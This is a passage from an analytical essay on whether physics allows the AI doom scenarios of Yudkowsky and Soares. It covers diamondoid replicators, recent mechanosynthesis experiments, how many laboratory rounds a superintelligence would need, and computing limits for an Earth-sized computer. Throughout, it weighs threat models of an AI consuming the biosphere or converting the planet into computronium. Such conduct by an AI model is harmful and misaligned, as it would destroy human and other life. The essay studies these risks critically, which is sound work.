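3. At room temperature, anything that flexible shakes too much to place atoms precisely.
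4. The replicator therefore needs enzymes, water and something like a ribosome to make the enzymes, and rigid arms would add little.

The conclusion goes too far, because construction might not need flexible catalysts even if digestion does. The tools that Drexler's followers have simulated for placing carbon do not resemble enzymes. A replicator could digest its food in a wet compartment and build in a dry one, but it would then have to move ingredients between the two, which is the problem Jones raised about the vacuum.

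### What laboratories have done

Two IBM physicists reported in 1990 that they had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, a few degrees above absolute zero, in about 22 hours. In 2003 a Japanese group removed and replaced single silicon atoms using mechanical force alone. In 2008 researchers used a similar technique to write "Si" in silicon atoms at room temperature in about an hour and a half. These experiments showed impressive control over atoms, but the patterns they produced were flat.

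Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with diamond, from the bottom up. They led a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. One of the group's simulations tested a tool that lowers a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface. The pair attached easily, but pulling the tool away usually pulled the pair off again, which is essentially the sticky fingers problem. A tool with germanium at its tip failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

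Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who was skeptical of Drexler's program, agreed to try the experiments. He gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging a diamond surface well enough to see whether an atom has arrived is extremely difficult, so an experimenter cannot tell whether an attempt has worked. By 2023, critics could fairly describe the field as almost dead.

Work on mechanosynthesis has since revived, using silicon. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialize atomically precise manufacturing. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface.

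They used a modified scanning tunneling microscope. An ordinary one passes a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a small electric current between the two. Here, a flat silicon chip replaces the tip, and the sharp objects are molecules standing upright on the surface below. Each molecule is used both to image the chip and to build on it. It is a small cage of mostly carbon atoms, with three legs and a germanium atom at the top. The germanium holds the pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair until it is needed.

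To place one pair, the operators:

1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive sites;
2. remove the iodine cap from a tool, some distance away;
3. line up the tool with the two sites and turn off the voltage;
4. bring the chip and tool together and draw them apart again, going 0.05 nanometers closer each time and taking an image after every attempt;
5. stop when the image shows that the tool has changed.

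If all goes well, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, its bond to the germanium breaks as the tool withdraws, and the pair settles across the two sites. The team could then add a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), covers work on bare silicon. About half the attempts with the same tool deposited carbon, and many of the others pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The researchers then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, and they used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

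| Tool | Surface | Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Bare silicon | Add a carbon pair | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Germanium | Prepared site | Add a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Germanium | Prepared site | Add a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Germanium | Prepared site | Extend one pair to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Germanium | Prepared site | Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
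| Carbon | Bare silicon | Remove a silicon atom | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Carbon | Bare silicon | Remove a silicon atom | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results count against Smalley's broader claims. Tools do stick to the atoms they handle, but the stickiness depends on which bond breaks first, and a designer can change that by replacing one atom in the tool or preparing the site. The reactions also work in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. Smalley's claim that only a short list of reactions would work has held up better, because experiments have so far only added carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon, and removed silicon or hydrogen.

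Current techniques are very far from building a replicator. At the success rates in the table, the four steps that make two adjacent four-atom chains would all succeed about 70 percent of the time. Freitas's simplest replicator has 70 million atoms. Placing them in pairs would take 35 million steps, and a 50 percent chance of finishing without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 50 million. The best carbon-adding step in the table fails about once in 36 attempts. Error correction would relax the requirement, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one of their operations had left behind.

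Speed is as large a problem. At one placement per minute, 35 million steps would take 67 years, whereas Drexler's figure is a million placements per second. Many tools working in parallel could help, but each of these tools delivers one carbon pair and is then used up. Chemists make the tools beforehand by ordinary methods, and a room full of equipment provides the vacuum, low temperature and imaging. A replicator would have to recharge or replace its own tools and check its own work.

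In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball looks back on the earlier excitement about nanotechnology and notes how closely the fears about it in 2000 resemble current fears about AI. He warns readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" again. After the 2026 experiments, his warning still largely applies to factories and replicators, but the experiments show that researchers can now test mechanosynthesis in practice and try to improve its success rates.

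### What algae prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology, where algae already copy themselves using sunlight. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Living things can also contain hard materials, because proteins can produce them, as they do in bone and wood.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the two authors treat this as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a limited designer. It works slowly. A mutation that improves reproductive success by 3 percent, which is a large effect, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. When it does spread, the time required is about

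2 ln(N)/s generations,

where N is the population size and s is the advantage. For 100,000 organisms, that gives 768 generations. (For a million it gives 921, and not the 2,763 in the supplement, which corresponds to an advantage of 1 percent.)

Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up again, because no series of small, useful changes leads to the direct route. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. An engineer can design a wheel or reroute a cable without making every intermediate version work.

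To show how far technology might surpass biology, the supplement describes an artificial red blood cell design that Freitas published in 1998. The cell is a diamond or sapphire pressure vessel about a micron wide that stores gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, but they argue that some design is likely to beat blood by a wide margin, even if the first thousand attempts do not.

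The existence of algae proves that a machine a micron wide can live on sunlight and simple chemicals and copy itself in a few hours, but not that a machine could do this if it were made of dry diamondoid, or in 100 seconds, or while eating everything it meets. Each part of the case for better replicators has a precedent. Human technology often outperforms evolution, for example, and aircraft carry far more than birds, though they can't copy themselves. People have beaten biology at many single tasks by using machines that depend on a whole economy for their parts. They have not yet beaten it at self-replication in the wild, the task evolution has worked on longest.

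A better replicator could also be biological. An engineered microbe could combine genes that evolution would never have brought together, and its designer could start from a cell that already works. This approach avoids most of Smalley's and Jones's objections, but the microbe would lack the features that made Drexler's machines so alarming, such as hard shells and very fast copying.

### The dispute over protein

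Yudkowsky often explains the weakness of biology by saying that "static cling" holds proteins together. The supplement uses the same image for the van der Waals forces between molecules, and contrasts them with the strong bonds in diamond. Critics with a background in physics and chemistry called this misleading. A protein is a long chain whose links are covalent, the same general kind of bond that holds diamond together. Weaker forces fold the chain into shape, and sometimes covalent bonds between sulfur atoms also hold it in place. Heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain, and some proteins refold correctly when they cool.

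Yudkowsky replied that the fuller description matters for organic chemistry but adds nothing to explaining how a much smarter adversary could kill people. He maintained that micron-sized machines built with strong bonds could tear through cells, and that evolution rarely finds such designs because small mutations seldom improve a tightly bonded structure. The supplement is more precise than the slogan, since one of its notes states that proteins have covalently linked backbones.

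The critics are right that "static cling" is a poor summary of a protein's chemistry. Yudkowsky is still right that a protein's folded shape is fragile and that weak forces hold cell membranes together. But bacteria already make proteins that punch holes in membranes, so a machine does not need to be made of diamond to kill a cell.

A carbon–carbon bond has an energy of about 0.5 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), about 120 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. A contact a hundredth as strong is barely above the thermal energy, so heat constantly breaks and remakes it. Such contacts make proteins soft, but they also let enzymes change shape. The bonds that make diamond strong also deprive it of this flexibility. A replicator needs strength for precise positioning and probably needs flexibility for digestion, so diamond's greater strength does not prove that it would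 make a better replicator than protein.

### How many experiments would it take?

Even if better replicators are possible, an AI would have to work out how to make them, which critics expect to take years in the laboratory. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that intelligence reduces the need for data but cannot remove it. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because every component has already been thoroughly tested, but nobody has a catalog of tested parts for nanomachines. Simulation doesn't replace this testing, because solving the known equations exactly is impractical for a large system, and approximations need checking against experiments.

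The post concludes that humans could probably delay such machines by years if they controlled access to good laboratories. It makes no claim about whether the machines are possible, and it acknowledges that better robots and automated factories could weaken its argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that inventing the technology is mostly a matter of thinking, and that the testing phase need not be long. A simple formula separates the two views. Let W be the time that human researchers would spend thinking, s the factor by which an AI thinks faster, n the number of rounds of experiment that must happen one after another, and r the length of each round. The total time is then

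W/s + nr.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people do, so it could do a century's worth of human thinking in under four days. Almost all the remaining time would be spent on experiments, and would equal the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round. Twenty rounds of one day each would take less than three weeks, but 500 rounds of a week each would take nearly ten years. An AI can run many experiments in parallel, but this saves no time when it needs the result of one to design the next.

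Replying under the post, Yudkowsky compared its reasoning to old doubts about protein folding. In 2008 he had argued only that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins specially chosen because they fold in simple ways, and AlphaFold 2 has since done more than that without being superintelligent. Choosing easy cases matters because a designer needs to understand only enough predictable molecules to build with. Others added that engineers routinely allow for what they don't know by making bridges stronger than necessary, and that an AI could include several alternative mechanisms in case one failed.

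AlphaFold is a less helpful precedent than it first appears, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. No comparable dataset exists for mechanosynthesis, where the two CBN papers together report outcomes for several hundred attempts.

The same papers provide a small test of how far theory can replace experiment. When Blue and colleagues replaced germanium with carbon, calculations showed the new bond to be about 0.3 electronvolts stronger than the competing bond. They predicted that the tool would favor removing silicon, and it did so in all 163 trials. With germanium, the two competing bonds differ by only a few hundredths of an electronvolt, too little for the calculations to predict the outcome. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was slightly stronger, which would suggest that the carbon should stay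 on the tool, but it usually transferred to the chip. A simulation of the whole motion gave the correct result.

Theory was reliable where the margin was large, which supports Yudkowsky's advice to choose easy cases. The experiments still produced surprises. Neighboring gaps in the silicon sometimes rearranged into a new structure, and one unwanted carbon product kept appearing. The researchers have narrowed its cause to two candidates. A replicator would combine thousands of different parts, and each interaction between them could produce a similar surprise. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people would, but there is little basis for a number as low as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

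Experiments could help resolve both disputes well before anyone builds a replicator. The case for better replicators would be much stronger if a laboratory built a stiff three-dimensional part at room temperature, recharged its tools automatically thousands of times, or made a working tool with another tool. It would be weaker if error rates stopped falling as the temperature rose toward that of a living cell, or if the list of reliable reactions stayed short despite sustained effort. To address the dispute over the number of experiments, researchers could ask AI systems to design molecular machines with several moving parts, record the predictions in advance, and count the rounds of testing each machine needs before it works.

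## What would physics let a planet-sized computer do?

Nobody knows how to build computronium, but physicists can set limits on a computer without knowing its design. For a computer with the mass of the Earth, one well-known limit allows about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second. Another, which accounts for the heat from erasing information, allows about 4 × 10³⁷. Both calculations are correct, and they differ so much because they assume different things about energy and heat.

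### Speed, memory, heat and distance

A computer works by passing from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that this time depends on the system's average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have. (Norman Margolus had earlier helped to propose the original computronium hardware.) The minimum time is πħ/2E, so the greatest possible number of operations per second is

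N = 2E/πħ,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor gets less energy and works more slowly.

An older bound uses the spread of the system's energy instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that a system can reach the limit combining the two bounds exactly only when the spread equals the average, but that other systems can come arbitrarily close to it. Therefore, only additional constraints could lower the limit.

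The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. That is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere, and about 10⁷⁵ bits for the Earth. Only a black hole reaches the bound, so it is very generous to anything else. Some small quantum computers already store one bit on a single atomic nucleus. Doing the same throughout ordinary matter would give about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram, or 6 × 10⁴⁹ for the whole planet.

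The Landauer limit concerns heat. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

bT ln 2

of energy, where b is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason is that the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its previous value, the information about that value has to go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must cost this much energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that the cost applies only to operations that lose information.

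Finally, no signal travels faster than light, so a message needs at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. For a computer the size of the Earth, that is 0.042 seconds. A calculation in which every step depends on a signal from the far side could take only about 23 steps per second. A planet-sized computer would therefore be best at work that it can split into many nearly independent pieces.

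### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applied limits of this kind to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-liter computer he called the "ultimate laptop". A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². If all of that energy goes into computing, the computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles and plays no part in computing. To use all of it, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 590 million degrees. Lloyd compared its memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang". It would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than the Bekenstein bound permits.

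Errors would also be a serious problem, because correcting them means getting rid of unwanted information, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's power output, would have to pass through an object the size of a milk carton.

Lloyd warned that engineers might never reach the limits and that controlling matter in such a state is far beyond current practice. Small quantum computers already run at the speed limit, but only for the tiny amounts of energy they put into each operation.

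He also estimated what ordinary matter could do. If each nucleus stores a bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the operations, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times per second. That gives roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram, with no need for an explosion. Getting data in and out would still be difficult, because reading and rewriting 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years at a trillion bits per second.

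Accounting for gravity lowers the limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives bounds for the ultimate laptop that are about a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. The effect on ordinary matter is much smaller, with the serial bound dropping from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹ operations per second.

### Two answers for the Earth

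The Earth's mass is 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Multiplying by Lloyd's figure for one kilogram gives the larger answer:

5.4 × 10⁵⁰ × 6.0 × 10²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second.

The smaller answer starts from sunlight. The Earth presents a disk of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square meters to the Sun and absorbs about 70 percent of the 1,360 watts that reach each square meter, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. If a computer uses all of this power to erase bits at 300 K, it can erase

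1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷ bits per second.

Even this is slightly optimistic, because no device can turn all the energy of sunlight into useful work.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 10³⁸. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter gives 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations per second for the whole Earth, so about 11 of the 38 powers of ten come from allowing the planet to become radiation. The other 27 arise because Lloyd's speed formula depends on the energy a computer contains, which it can in principle reuse, while the sunlight calculation depends on the energy it turns into heat and assumes that every operation erases a bit.

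Waste heat limits a planet-sized computer just as it limits replicators, so a better source of power would not help much. A ball the size of the Earth at 300 K can radiate at most 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A hotter computer could do more, because the energy needed for each erasure rises in proportion to T, while the heat that the surface can radiate rises with T⁴. The number of erasures per second therefore rises with T³, and at 1,000 K it would be 37 times higher than at 300 K. A computer with a fixed supply of power, however, could do more by running cold, like the huge outer shells of a Matrioshka brain.

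An AI running on a computer that erases a bit at every step would need the Earth's surface to collect sunlight and get rid of heat, but it would have little use for the rock underneath, except perhaps as material for collecting more sunlight in space. By Lloyd's estimate, four grams of ordinary matter could perform the 4 × 10³⁷ operations per second that sunlight could power. If the matter worked a million times more slowly, four tonnes would be enough. Using the surface this way would still threaten living things, since nearly all of them are at or near it.

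### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid much of the heat that Landauer's principle requires if it rarely erases anything. Some operations, such as NOT, lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it is easy to undo. AND does lose information. It gives 1 only if both input bits are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from any of three inputs.

A reversible computer replaces AND with an operation that keeps its inputs. The best-known example is the Toffoli gate, named after one of the inventors of computronium. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, leaving those two unchanged. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original state.

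In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The computer:

1. runs the program and records every step;
2. copies the answer into blank memory;
3. runs the program backward, using the record to return everything else to its original state.

The answer remains and the computer has erased nothing, so no known law of physics sets a minimum on the heat a computation must produce. The gap between 10³⁷ and 10⁶⁴ could therefore shrink in principle.

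Reversible computing takes roughly twice the work, because the computer must also run each calculation backward. In the simplest version of Bennett's method, the record grows for as long as the program runs, so long calculations need a lot of memory. The computer must still erase its errors. A computer running on the Earth's sunlight could perform 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations per second only if it erased no more than one bit per 10²⁷ operations, including erasures to correct errors.

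It also has to run slowly. When a circuit gradually charges a wire through some resistance, the energy it wastes is proportional to the speed, so halving the speed halves the waste per operation. Suppose that a computer has n gates, that each performs f operations per second, and that each operation wastes an amount of energy af, where a is a constant. The total power is then P = naf², and the total number of operations per second is

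nf = √(nP/a).

With the same power, a reversible computer with a hundred times as many gates can do ten times as much computing, with each gate running a tenth as fast. Turning more of the planet's mass into hardware therefore helps even when the supply of sunlight is fixed, although each doubling of the hardware adds only about 41 percent more computing.

Practical work is at an early stage. In September 2025 the London company Vaire Computing reported that its first test chip had recovered energy in an array of capacitors and a simple memory circuit. The company has not yet demonstrated computation with reversible logic gates on that chip, but it plans a processor for running AI models in 2027.

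### How far away are current chips?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is a convenient benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI lists its power as 700 watts. It therefore uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some 120 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because each 8-bit operation involves many smaller steps. If it involves a thousand, the chip uses about 120,000 times the limit per step.

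According to Cottier's (2026) analysis for Epoch AI, *Largest AI Data Center*, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s on March 31, 2026. Together they could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, or one four-millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

*Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts, describes a standard server that contains eight H100 chips, weighs 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. The sunlight the Earth absorbs could power 12 trillion of these servers if cooling and other equipment took no power. Together they would weigh less than a billionth as much as the Earth. Servers with the same total mass as the Earth would need more power than the Sun produces.

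| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All AI chips in the world, March 2026 | 4 × 10²² |
| H100 servers using all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Erasing one bit per operation at 300 K with the same sunlight | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| The Earth as ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus, ignoring heat | 6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| The Earth with all its mass as usable energy | 3 × 10⁷⁵ |

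The first three rows count 8-bit operations and the others count operations on single bits, but this makes little difference on such a scale.

Growth might eventually close the factor of 10¹⁵ between the world's AI chips and the sunlight limit. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If the world total could keep growing at that rate, it would reach the sunlight limit of 4 × 10³⁷ operations per second in about 38 years. The supply of chips and power would probably hold growth back well before then. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would take 250 years to reach the performance of the ultimate laptop, but he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last.

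Some companies hope to escape the Earth's limits on power by putting data centers in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites to serve as data centers. SpaceX described them in its application as a first step toward a civilization that can use the full power of the Sun. The proposal itself is much more modest, since the satellites would orbit the Earth at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote in February that launching a million tons of satellites a year could add 100 gigawatts of AI computing each year. At that rate, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to match the output of the Sun.

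### Would a black hole stop an intelligence explosion?

Roberts argues that extreme predictions about AI rely on what is logically possible and neglect what is physically possible. An AI runs on hardware with physical limits, so a cycle of self-improvement has to stop somewhere.

He expects money to be the first obstacle. The best AI systems of the time needed supercomputers that cost about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, companies can afford two or three more, and about five would use up the world's economic output. The next obstacle is technology. Silicon transistors can shrink by only about another factor of four before heat starts to cause errors, and signals take longer to cross larger data centers. The last obstacle is gravity, because about 10³⁷ chips brought together in servers like today's would collapse into a black hole.

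Roberts concludes that physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who think of it as a technology, even an extremely powerful one. He hopes that careful use of physics will rule out the most extreme risks and leave a shorter list to worry about.

Roberts is right that no computer can be infinitely powerful, but his final limit is too high to affect the scenarios in which an AI converts the Earth. A black hole made of 10³⁷ chips would have roughly the mass of 50 trillion Earths. Heat would stop a planet-sized computer from running at full speed long before gravity crushed it. Roberts also says he does not know whether physics would prevent an AI from using the internet to create artificial life, which is the more urgent question.

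His economic limits are more relevant to the near future, but they are less firm. To illustrate how hard it is to supply power, he imagined a cluster of 8 million chips, about 360 times the size of the largest publicly known AI cluster at the time. Epoch AI puts the largest single site in May 2026 at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, so the record has already risen more than thirtyfold.

### Is there one best material for computing?

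The physicist Suzanne Gildert objects on different grounds in *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* (2011), arguing that computronium cannot exist because no arrangement of matter is best for every computation.

She compares two tasks. In a simple video game, each pixel might depend only on its own previous value, so a chip with thousands of small processors can update all the pixels at once. But suppose that the task is to find the hundredth value of a sequence in which each number is calculated from the last, such as

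zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1.

Here each step has to wait for the one before. Most of the small processors would sit idle, and a single fast one would do better. A universal computer could run both programs, but not necessarily efficiently.

Gildert argues that material that rearranged itself for each task would need time and computing power to do so, and that its designer would need to know in advance what kinds of problem to expect. She also points out that matter is already very good at computing its own behavior. A helium atom "calculates" its own energy levels with far fewer resources than a computer needs to simulate them. Making matter compute something people care about takes extra resources.

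Lloyd's paper supports her on both points. The maximum total speed is the same for every design, but a computer for parallel work should spread its energy over a large volume, while one for serial work should concentrate it. Lloyd also describes a collision between two heavy nuclei as a computation of about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. The collision is very fast, but nobody could use it for ordinary tasks such as word processing. The number of operations a piece of matter could perform is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work anyone could get out of it.

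One reply, published by Futurismic (2011), was that Gildert had the definition "very wrong indeed", because computronium does not have to be matter in which every atom computes. A stronger reply is that an AI deciding whether to convert the Earth only needs a material much better than existing computers, not a perfect one. Suppose an adaptable material is a thousand times less efficient than the ideal arrangement for each task. If the ideal is the Landauer limit, the material would still use about 120,000 times less energy per operation than an H100, or about 120 times less if each 8-bit operation counts as a thousand smaller ones.

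Gildert's objection counts against strictly defining computronium as the best possible computer, unless the definition also specifies a task. But it does little to weaken the motive for converting the planet, because even without better chips, H100 servers running on the Earth's sunlight would provide about five million times as much computing as all the AI chips in the world in March 2026.

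## When does an argument from physical law carry weight?

Lloyd calculated the speed of a laptop that would run at 590 million degrees, and Freitas calculated how fast replicators could spread before anyone had designed one in full. Nobody can check such results by building the machine, and some critics have dismissed molecular nanotechnology as pseudoscience for that reason. Yudkowsky replied to them in his 2007 essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*

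### Flying machines crash

Yudkowsky argues that a precise physical theory should be trusted over a surface-level generalization. Before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, "all flying machines crash" was a fair summary of attempts at powered flight, but a theory of aerodynamics precise enough to explain each crash would also have predicted that the Wrights' machine would fly. In the same way, he argues, "nobody has ever seen an artificial nanomachine" does not outweigh the physical models that engineers use to simulate a molecular gear. A critic who thinks the gear would behave differently has to find a flaw in the simulation or propose new physics.

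Yudkowsky is less confident about a complete nanofactory. Nobody has calculated one atom by atom, and the case for it depends on abstract reasoning from established science, a kind of reasoning that sometimes goes wrong. That a nanofactory is possible therefore remains "merely a best guess" until somebody builds one. But he thinks it is worse to flatly deny that one is possible, because that contradicts the best available extrapolation without a reason.

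The Wrights lacked the precise theory that his example assumes. The accepted value of one constant in the lift formula was about 50 percent too high, and their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and designed their later machines from the results. The formula had the right form, but they needed experiments to get the right numbers. Nanotechnology is in a similar position, since physicists know the equations that govern atoms but can solve them only approximately for anything large.

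Stuart, a reader who commented on the essay, suggested judging an unbuilt technology by whether something like it already exists, whether we understand how that thing works, and whether current methods can approach it without new concepts. He concluded that nanotechnology in 2007 was about where flight had been in 1900, while AI was where flight had been in 1200. His questions were sensible, but he ranked the two fields in the wrong order. AI now proves famous conjectures, while the best published mechanosynthesis experiments place carbon atoms a pair at a time.

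### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler's name for the disciplined form of this reasoning is exploratory engineering, which the historian Patrick McCray (2015), in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, explains in Drexler's words as "designing things that we can't yet build". Drexler practiced it before he turned to nanotechnology. His 1979 master's thesis at MIT was about solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight to push a spacecraft. The method works roughly as follows:

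1. Start from an effect that physicists already understand. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, light pushes on a perfectly reflecting sail with a force of about 9 newtons per square kilometer.
2. Use only materials and models that physicists already trust. A passage from *Nanosystems* that Phoenix quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* rules out any device that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted models.
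3. Where something is uncertain, assume the worse case and leave a margin.
4. Calculate what the design could do, and treat the answer as a minimum.
5. Make no claim about what the device would cost or when anyone will build it.

The physics behind solar sails was right, but it could not be used to predict how long it would take to fly one. Drexler's thesis described a sail several kilometers across and a machine, small enough to fit in the Space Shuttle, that would make the sail's ultra-thin metal film in orbit. He also made small samples of the film in a laboratory. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had already proposed sending a solar sail to meet Halley's Comet in 1986, but inflation and budget deficits ended that mission. The Japanese probe IKAROS finally sailed on sunlight in 2010, with a sail about 14 meters wide.

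The method can support the conclusion that machines at least as good as the analyzed design are physically possible. It cannot show that the design is the best one, that there is a practical way to build it, or that anybody will want it. Much better machines may also be possible. *Nanosystems* analyzed computers made of sliding rods because their behavior was easier to calculate than the behavior of electronic computers. Four years later, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Drexler and Merkle studied a more advanced design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though their assumptions were less cautious.

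Whether an assumption is cautious also depends on the calculation's purpose, as Yudkowsky's objection to Freitas's fragile replicators showed. Yudkowsky and Soares regard Freitas's result as a middling estimate. They suggest that the true minimum time to consume the living world, starting from a single replicator, might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years.

Large systems present a further difficulty, because many parts have to work together. Suppose that a replicator needs ten functions, and the proposed mechanism for each has an 80 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But suppose the designer has three independent mechanisms to choose from for each function. The chance that at least one will work every time is then

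(1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

This is a good reason to study several ways of doing the same thing. The table of contents Drexler published for *Nanosystems* lists a section on multiple ways to synthesize diamond, and another on gaining "confidence from 'uncertainty'". But the calculation assumes that the alternatives fail for unrelated reasons, and contamination in a dry machine could defeat all three mechanisms at once.

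Phoenix argues that scientists who cannot find a specific error in Drexler's work should say "I don't know" and let engineers try it. That is reasonable for the parts Drexler calculated, but less persuasive for a complete factory or replicator, because nobody has done the calculations that scientists would need to check. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, works through the first five of the book's sixteen chapters and concludes that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggests. He also finds only a handful of relevant experiments.

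### The rocket on paper

Drexler's favorite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) when nobody had flown a liquid-fueled rocket. His central equation gives the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel, and m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone.

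The encyclopedia article *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky* gives his figure for the speed needed for a low orbit as 8,000 meters per second. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which releases about 15.9 million joules for each kilogram of water formed. If all of that energy went into the exhaust, it would leave at

√(2 × 15.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 5,600 meters per second,

and the rocket would have to weigh about four times as much full as empty.

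In practice, the best hydrogen engines expel exhaust at about 4,500 meters per second, while air resistance and gravity raise the speed the rocket needs to around 9,400. The mass ratio then doubles to about eight, leaving an eighth of the starting weight for the engines, tanks and cargo. Dropping empty tanks on the way up makes the job much easier. With two stages that each supply half the speed, each stage needs a ratio of only about 2.8.

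The argument was strong because Tsiolkovsky's answer was a single-digit number that remained achievable under much less favorable assumptions. A steel space elevator also breaks no physical law, but it needs a taper ratio of 10³³. Tsiolkovsky's argument also relied on little more than the conservation of momentum and a heat of combustion that chemists had already measured.

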